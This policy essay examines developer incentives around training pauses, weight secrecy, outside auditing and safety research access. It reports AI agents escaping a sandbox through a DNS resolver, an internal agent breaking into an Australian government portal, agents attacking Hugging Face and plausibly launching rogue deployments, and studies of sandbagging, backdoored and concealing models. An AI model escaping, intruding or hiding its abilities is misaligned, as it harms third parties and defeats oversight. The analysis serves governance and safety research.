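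OpenAI also faced other pressures. By 10 August members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and several senior safety staff had left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left had there been no pause. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these pressures mattered.

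OpenAI seems to have paused without a comfortable lead. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by then. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold anyway. So a developer may slow down without a lead over its nearest rival, at least for a few weeks after a public failure.

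The gap between closed and open models may still have made the decision easier, because a two-week pause used up about a tenth or less of the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI had estimated. But Anthropic and Google were more likely to benefit from the delay, and neither needs a copy of OpenAI's weights to compete with OpenAI.

The new safeguards also created a lasting need for extra computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring systems used about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored. This is a mild case of the handicap that Bostrom described. A company can accept it without being far ahead of its competitors, but it would need a large lead to accept a safeguard that made its models a hundred times slower.

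The second pause began after 20 September. During a test of its ability to search for information, an agent without internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into numerical ones. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened its controls in August. The company stopped all use of its most capable models and said it would resume training once it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break the system.

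During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pause ended on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

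An incident clearly started this pause, and the conditions for ending it were technical. But OpenAI set those conditions and decided when it had met them, so outsiders can't know whether fear of falling behind shortened the work. Together the two pauses lasted less than a month. They are good evidence that a developer will stop to repair a fault it has seen, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for six months to deal with a danger it had not yet observed.

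A rival that wanted to slow down only while OpenAI did would have had trouble, because it would have learned late when OpenAI paused or resumed training. OpenAI described the first training pause only when it was over, and news of its return to training in October came about three weeks after the event.

### Anthropic's pledge and the calls to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued, much as Bostrom does, that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The revised policy still promised to delay development if Anthropic both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

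Rivals seem to have driven this decision more than any incident or government. The new promise makes caution depend on having a lead, as advocates of restriction would predict. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead and how large the risk is. In August, when it was at least close to the front, it decided that its safeguards were enough. That may have been correct, but it also shows how easily a company with a lead can see no need to slow down. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once a pause would have hurt its business.

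A month later, Dario Amodei changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He also blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him.

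Karpf agreed about the race but didn't trust Amodei, who was proposing to regulate it. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A company in that position gains if it and its competitors all have to slow down. Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine. Concern and commercial interest are hard to separate from outside because both lead to the same proposal.

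Another explanation, based on Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, is that Amodei may have wanted a slowdown that no company could bring about alone. The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also fits this explanation. It had 1,386 signatories by September. Most of them would gain less than a chief executive from keeping the companies in their current order, though many presumably own shares. Their statement suggests that people inside the leading companies didn't think any company's lead was long enough.

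A company's own actions are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its calls for others to slow down, which require little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out both voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken and principles for new laws. OpenAI said in September that it would develop safety standards with other companies "with or without government support". By October, its plan for pacing combined joint action by developers with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

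Neither company has offered to stop for long. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while limiting how far superintelligence surpasses people.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also be cautious by withholding a finished model from sale. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. A test result seems to have caused the delay. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, which made the result harder to ignore, but the federal government was also reviewing new models under a voluntary scheme whose details it had not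 published. It is unknown how much officials influenced the timing.

By the autumn of 2026, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had models far stronger than the ones they sold. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found the models hard to contain or control. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

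A company loses sales by holding back a finished model. Safety tests seem to be the main reason for doing so, but the company may also have commercial reasons to wait. A frontier model takes a lot of computing power to serve to customers, and competitors can't distill a model they can't use. If the company's own researchers keep using the model, it may even help them build the next one sooner. Reports about unreleased models therefore don't show whether a company is using its lead for safety or to speed up development.

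Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress, only deployed models can cause a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. A company that races in secret can therefore endanger its rivals and everyone else before they know its model exists.

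## What outside testers can find with and without the weights

A developer that skimps on safety may go for years without a disaster. But if outsiders find a fault and publish it, customers may leave, regulators may step in and staff may resign. Fear of exposure gives a developer a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Keeping weights secret could weaken that fear, because outsiders usually can't examine a closed model as thoroughly as one they can download.

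### How the risk of exposure affects a developer

Let g be the amount a developer saves by skipping a safety check, p the probability that outsiders expose the fault the check would have caught, and L the loss that follows exposure. A developer that cares about nothing else skips the check when

g > pL

The earlier condition for delay included only the loss from a serious failure, but exposure can also cause a loss when no failure occurs.

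Suppose a check costs a developer $30 million in staff time, computing power and delay, and the developer would lose $200 million in business if outsiders exposed the fault the check would have caught. The check is worth doing if the probability of exposure, p, is above 15%. Exposure requires somebody to look for the fault, find it and make it public, so p is the product of three probabilities. With published weights, these might be 80%, 50% and 75%, which makes p 30% and the expected loss $60 million, so the developer does the check. If withholding the weights cuts them to 60%, 30% and 50%, p falls to 9% and the expected loss to $18 million, so the developer skips it.

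The developer could make up for this by inviting in an expert tester. Someone is then certain to look and, with good access, finds the fault half the time. If the contract lets the developer hold back bad news, so that only a quarter of such findings become public, p is 12.5% and the developer still does better by skipping the check. If the tester has a firm right to publish, and three quarters become public, p is 37.5% and the developer does the check. A tester's freedom to publish can therefore matter as much as the depth of access.

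A restriction may also change L. The developer of a closed model can limit the damage to its reputation by repairing the fault quickly. A company that has published the weights can't, but it may have fewer paying customers to lose.

### What each kind of access can reveal

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mostly of sending questions and reading the answers, which researchers call black-box testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why this can't support strong claims about safety. Testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, and they may never think of the ones that cause rare failures. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. And when a model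 gives a bad answer, testers have little idea what caused it.

White-box testing lets outside testers examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives conservatives and liberals the answers each wants to hear. By asking questions, the tester can collect examples of flattery, but a hundred honest answers don't guarantee that the next one will be honest. A tester who can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering, can check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model probably can't adjust its answers to suit those politics.

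Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results. The table combines their categories with the more detailed ones in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What a tester can do | Faults this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send requests and read answers | Bad behaviour in everyday answers; safeguards that fail against known tricks |
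| Use with safeguards off | Question a version that doesn't refuse, with filters disabled | Dangerous abilities that refusals normally hide |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Abilities the model has but doesn't show; safeguards that come off easily |
| View of internal states | Read and alter activations | Hidden knowledge, possible signs of deception, and failures that only very unusual inputs trigger |
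| Full weights | All of the above on the tester's own machines | The same faults, but anyone can repeat the tests without permission |
| Documents and staff | Read training records and internal results; interview employees | Skipped checks, bad training data and risky use inside the company |

In principle, a developer can keep its weights secret without making faults any harder to find. Of the techniques that Casper and colleagues list, only copying the weights requires the developer to hand them over. Testers could carry out the others through a special connection to the developer's servers or in a secure room at its offices.

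Testers with their own copy of the weights have an independence that access through the developer doesn't give them. The developer can't watch their work, limit their requests or withdraw the model halfway through, and another group can repeat the test on the same model years later. Deep access through the developer also carries a security risk. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and Casper and colleagues warn that some internal data would let a tester reconstruct weights. A developer that fears theft therefore has a reason to refuse testers the access that would make up for not having the weights.

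Testers can also use open models to find faults in closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as inputs that researchers optimised on an open model, to which they had full access, and then tried on the closed models. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't change what outsiders can see of Anthropic's models, but it could leave testers with older or weaker models to develop such attacks on.

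*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it shows how a system behaves and can be used on systems of any design. Black-box testing also carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access.

### Do testers with deeper access find more?

Recent experiments give mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty, and further training made it less likely to disclose that behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools, and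 counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which didn't look inside the model. That tool used a second AI to write many varied passages, which the hidden-behaviour model then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered internal states raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which tried to push models towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

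So testers may gain more from asking better questions than from seeing a model's internals. But the best tool works only if users can submit raw text without the usual chat format, and many commercial services don't allow that. The investigator was also a fairly small AI model, and a human expert might make better use of the internal data. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they published the models, so anyone can check the result.

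*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team, which didn't know which two, had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal states. It identified one of the two deceptive models, missed the other and wrongly judged all three honest models to be deceptive.

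The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both deceptive models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deceptive. The game involved one team of testers and few models, and the models' makers set out to fool the testers, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to deceive by accident could be easier to catch.

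False accusations matter for incentives because they also hurt developers that did the check. If f is the probability that testers wrongly accuse such a developer, doing the check lowers the chance of an accusation only by p − f. The developer then skips it when

g > (p − f)L

In the earlier example, with p at 30%, a false accusation rate of 20% reduces the benefit of the check from $60 million to $20 million, so the developer no longer runs it. More testers with more access will therefore make developers more careful only if the testers can tell careful companies from careless ones. In the auditing game, testers couldn't do this even with access to the models' internals.

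### What stands between testers and closed models

Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get around them, which developers' terms of use commonly forbid. A tester can look just like a criminal to the developer, which can close either one's account. A researcher who needs the account for other work therefore has good reason to avoid sensitive subjects. Researchers who run a downloaded model don't face this risk, because the developer can't cut off their access.

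Invited testers have different problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as it stood at the end of 2025. Most testers had no more access than the public. The few who had more usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what these testers examined, when, and what they published. Testers rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internals. Many also struggled with low request limits, developers who updated the model mid-test, and overloaded services that switched to a weaker version without telling them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends, but their complaints about access match what Casper and colleagues had found two years earlier.

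Outside testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer tests can delay a release, so a company in a close race has a reason to keep them short.

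Developers also choose their testers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a few well-resourced organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous outside evaluations. Those organisations need the developer's goodwill to test its next model, even if they take no money from it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen had a strong interest in pleasing the energy company Enron because it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it.

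Even so, limited testing has improved models. British and American government testers have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders notice faults the companies missed. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, where developers do more of their own checks because they expect outside scrutiny.

### Evaluators inside the companies

During 2026, the companies gave some evaluators much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it could use the companies' most capable internal models and see private information about how staff used them. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which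 they would run without people's knowledge. It said that the redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Nobody could have reached this result by downloading a published model, because it depended on how the companies ran and monitored models they hadn't released.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff did, and it ruled out those that held shares in the company.

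Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it.

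The private documents changed what outsiders could conclude, and a copy of the weights would not have revealed the same information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

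OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including a principle that gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations to work inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

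Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted).

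Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

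These evaluators are almost certain to look for problems, and they are more likely than outsiders to find them. Publication is less certain, especially when a developer can remove evidence to protect its lead. The arrangements are also mostly voluntary, so a company that expects bad findings can offer less access next time. As a result, the developers that most need scrutiny may get the least.

### What the weights leave hidden

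Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can assess one model correctly and still misjudge its developer. A company may have dozens of versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than its public product. The safety of a service also depends on its filters, the tools the model can use and how closely the company monitors it, all of which can change quickly. Somebody who downloads the weights can therefore test the model thoroughly without learning whether the developer's own service is safe.

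Weights also don't contain a record of how the developer trained the model, so a tester can't learn from them which data the company left out, which warnings it ignored or which checks it skipped. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O’Brien and colleagues argue that a science of managing open models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. A developer that publishes only its weights may face less scrutiny of its safety practice than a closed developer that lets inspectors read its files.

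Publishing weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that more people can find and fix faults in open models, but many lack the computing power, data or expertise to do so. Most can't run a model as large as Kimi K3. CSET added that people who modify open models often test the new versions less rigorously than the developer tested the original. The best-known models probably attract plenty of attention. DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But there may be no one who carefully examines a less famous release.

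Ordinary users, by contrast, constantly test popular closed models by using them. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found, without access to the weights, that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could fix this by returning to an earlier version because it controlled the model. Faults that show up in everyday conversation may be more likely to be found in a widely used closed model than in an open one with few users. Weights and deeper access matter more for finding rare failures and hidden abilities, which may also be more dangerous.

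### Protecting testers and giving them rights

Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that protect people who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice. To be of much use, a safe harbour would have to protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, since a researcher may lose access long before anyone goes to court. More people would then be willing to test models, and they could publish with less fear, but they still couldn't see anything the developer keeps private.

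A reporting channel can help with faults that outsiders have already found. Many software companies pay people who report security flaws, and Brundage and colleagues see this as a useful addition to formal audits. They also want findings to become public eventually, because a private report lets the developer repair the fault without public embarrassment. A rule that gives the company a fixed time to fix the problem before publication offers users some protection and still exposes the company to some embarrassment.

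For professional auditors, the paper proposes accreditation, limits on conflicts of interest, and a body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States has for financial auditing. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but this wasn't yet feasible. The paper recommends the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

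Some of this had become practice by late 2026. The EU code requires signatories to involve independent outside evaluators under certain conditions and to give them "appropriate" access, though Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't define "appropriate". A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what the evaluator is testing. Companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to use external auditors or evaluators. METR and Apollo Research have won the right to describe the limits on their own work. But safe harbours were still only a recommendation in Brundage and colleagues' paper, and a contract with METR doesn't help a university researcher whom no company has invited.

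### Incidents that only the developer can see

Some failures cannot be detected in any model that outsiders can use. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get private data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed.

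OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, though the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

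The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The agency caused part of the delay, but most of it came before OpenAI sent the email. During those months Australia depended on OpenAI to search its own logs, recognise what had happened and decide to report it. Publishing the weights of OpenAI's commercial models wouldn't have helped, because the agent was internal. An evaluator with access to the logs might have found the break-in sooner.

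OpenAI's other disclosures, including the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape through a DNS resolver, also rest largely on its own investigations. Outsiders can count the incidents it reports but not those it missed or left out. A company may report more incidents than its competitors because its agents cause more or because it searches harder for them.

The same calculation applies to reporting an incident as to skipping a check. If admitting an incident costs a company $10 million and having someone else expose it costs $100 million, a company that cares only about money reports it when the chance of exposure is above 10%. OpenAI reported the break-in at Services Australia even though that chance may have been low, since the agency apparently hadn't noticed it. A heavy penalty for every incident could discourage companies from searching their logs, because they can't report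 what they haven't found. Penalizing late reporting, requiring companies to search their logs, and letting inspectors check those logs would together avoid most of that problem.

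## How safety research depends on access to models

Research affects a developer's incentives by making safeguards faster or cheaper. A company that rejects a safeguard because it is slow or expensive may adopt it once somebody improves it, even if no outsider is threatening to expose the company. If restricting weights leaves fewer people able to do this research, safeguards will stay slow or expensive for longer, and developers will have less reason to use them.

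### From an open model to Google's Gemini

Work on detecting dangerous requests shows how a cheaper method can reach a frontier developer. A developer can have a second language model read every request, but this may double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. An activation probe is far cheaper. This small classifier adds almost no computation because it reads activations the main model has already computed for the request.

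In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes did about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the serious ones, while the best language model caught 55%. The researchers therefore ran the probe on every conversation and passed its most uncertain cases to a language model. This worked better than using either alone with the same computing power.

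Seven months later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind had adapted probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs, trained on short prompts, failed on long ones, where a few harmful lines can get lost among thousands of harmless ones. The team's preferred design, which builds on a technique from McKenzie and colleagues, responds to the most suspicious short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Combining probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the uncertain cases, produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini, but the probes do little to stop attackers who keep adapting.

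Suppose, with invented figures, that checking every request with a language model costs a company $500 million a year and saves it $100 million in losses from misuse. The company won't run the checks at that price, but it will if the price falls to $10 million, even without a new rule or any change in its rivals' behavior.

A developer could pay for such research itself, but it may not gain enough to justify the cost. If a method costs $60 million and would save each of three developers $40 million, none will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $120 million to the three together. A developer that does pay may keep the result to itself. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, warned that companies were increasingly keeping findings internal. Outsiders who publish their methods avoid both problems, but they need a suitable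 model to work on.

### Which research needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (CSET, 2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles sorted the ways researchers use language models into eight categories. Five require weights, including compressing a model and merging it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly require them. Only prompting works equally well without them. Almost all of the 137 uses of closed models they found in papers were prompting. They found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, but had to search for those specifically.

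Their study covers research of every kind, but the same division applies to alignment:

| Kind of research | What researchers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour | Weights, or a service that shows internal states |
| Training methods | Change a model's behaviour by training it further | Weights for most new methods; a commercial fine-tuning service for simple ones |
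| Model organisms | Deliberately build a misaligned model, then test whether tools can detect or repair it | Usually weights |
| Data filtering | Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Data, training code and enough computing power to train a model |
| Red-teaming and tests of ability | Send requests and study the answers | Ordinary access, though weights help in designing attacks |
| Theory and policy | Analyse incentives, goals and institutions | Often no model at all |

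Commercial fine-tuning is a poor substitute for access to model weights. The OpenAI service that Miller and colleagues examined accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and offered only a few settings. Researchers could track a few measures of progress but couldn't see what had changed inside the model. They could train a model to flatter users, for example, but couldn't find out which internal changes produced the flattery.

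Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the cause of a behaviour and then change it. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that identified the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for refusing harmful requests. The team edited those layers to make the models harder to trick, without making them worse at answering harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues also needed weights to build the models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*.

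To study data filtering, researchers need more than published weights because they have to train a model from scratch. Casper and colleagues report that one group's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. In some experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, but it failed in one that used OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer with its own training pipeline can test such methods more easily than somebody who downloads its finished model.

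Experiments on published weights are easier to repeat, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models whenever possible, and reviewers to demand a justification when researchers don't. This advice would be too strict for work on the newest abilities, which may exist only in closed models.

### How much safety research uses open models, and who does it

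There seems to be no direct count of safety papers that use open-weight models, but the topics of safety papers allow a rough estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, together 48%. Most work on these two topics needs access to weights, so open models probably support a large part of the field. Some of these papers may be theoretical or use a company's private model, but many papers on other topics, such as attacks and safeguards, also use weights.

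*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of what researchers have learned about particular models, supports this estimate. It extracted 1,026 findings from papers at one of the same conferences. Most came from measuring and comparing models without changing anything inside them. Researchers who intervened in a model or directly observed a pattern in its behaviour mostly used open models. The catalogue covers AI research generally, and it analysed only the papers that looked most relevant.

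Most published safety research comes from outside the leading companies. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48 papers, and the Canadian institute Mila led 46. Organisations and funders that specialise in safety had a verified connection to about a quarter of the papers, and recent growth has come mainly from researchers outside that group.

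These figures understate what companies do, since internal research and technical reports don't appear in conference proceedings. The count includes only five papers on model organisms, for instance, although such work is common elsewhere. Paper counts also don't measure quality. In a discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one commenter took the companies' output of about 90 papers as evidence that most safety research happens outside them. Another objected to counting papers but still thought outsiders had probably done more to advance safety relative to capability.

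Miller and colleagues found that nearly 90% of papers that needed open weights had academic authors, about 50% had company authors, and about 35% had both. Restricting open weights would therefore also affect company researchers who collaborate with universities or want to publish work that others can check.

### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Research on a weak open model makes safety cheaper for a frontier developer only if the results hold for the developer's own models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such results generally do. Their best evidence concerns steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

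In one experiment, researchers took a model of half a billion parameters that misbehaved whenever it saw a secret trigger, and found a steering vector that suppressed the misbehaviour. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and in those too the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another group transferred steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for the larger model. Each experiment used less than $80 of computing time, so outsiders can afford this kind of work.

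Neither experiment tested a steering vector on anything close to a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest model in those tests. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that models of different sizes represent words in similar ways, which makes further transfer plausible. But a stronger model may have abilities that a weaker one lacks, such as recognising a test or planning a deception over many steps, so a detector that works on the weaker model might miss deception by the stronger one.

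Google's experience suggests that a method can transfer to a new model but still need more work on its details. The basic idea of the probe worked on Gemini, but existing designs performed poorly on the long prompts that users send. Outsiders could have discovered some of this by trying long prompts on an open model, but they couldn't have tested the probes on Gemini's activations or samples of its real traffic. The full finding therefore required access to a frontier service.

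Misbehaviour first seen at a frontier company can also appear in publicly available models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, published that September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to reproduce the behaviours behind the attack in a simulated environment. An automated investigator given a general description could also elicit similar behaviour, though some behaviours took far more computing power than others. However, the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, and finding an unknown problem before an accident would be harder.

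Researchers often work on models well behind the frontier even when they have a choice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, found that the median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best model on Epoch AI's index, or roughly one generation behind. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication. By comparison, the open model Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points in April 2026. The audit covers fields beyond safety, such as medicine, and can't show whether newer models would have changed a particular conclusion. Still, it suggests that slow publishing and scarce computing power, along with closed weights, hold back academic research.

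### Whether outsiders help safety more than capability

People who study a published model can make it more capable as well as safer. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that if a company keeps its AI secret, outsiders can't work directly on its safety, but they can't work on its effectiveness either, so at first "it may look like a tie".

Bostrom thought outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety. A developer soon learns whether its AI can complete a task, but may get little objective feedback about whether the AI would be safe in a new situation. Optimism and groupthink can then distort the developer's judgement, and people outside the group can correct it. As a possible parallel, he mentioned flu researchers and epidemiologists, who were debating whether to continue experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more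 easily.

Safety is also a public good, since people benefit from a safe AI whether or not they helped pay for it. A company captures more of the gain from a better product, so it has a stronger incentive to work on capability than on safety. Outside researchers and their funders don't own the product, so they may devote a larger share of their effort to safety.

Bostrom presented this as speculation and saw ways it could fail. Outsiders may find capability work more fun than safety work, or a better way to show off their skill. If a developer is unusually altruistic and careful, opening its work to less conscientious people could reduce the share of effort that goes into safety. He added that most groups will believe they are unusually careful, so they could easily use this exception as an excuse for secrecy. He also expected safety researchers to share their work anyway, so greater openness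 about everything would speed up capability research more than safety research, leaving less time to solve the control problem.

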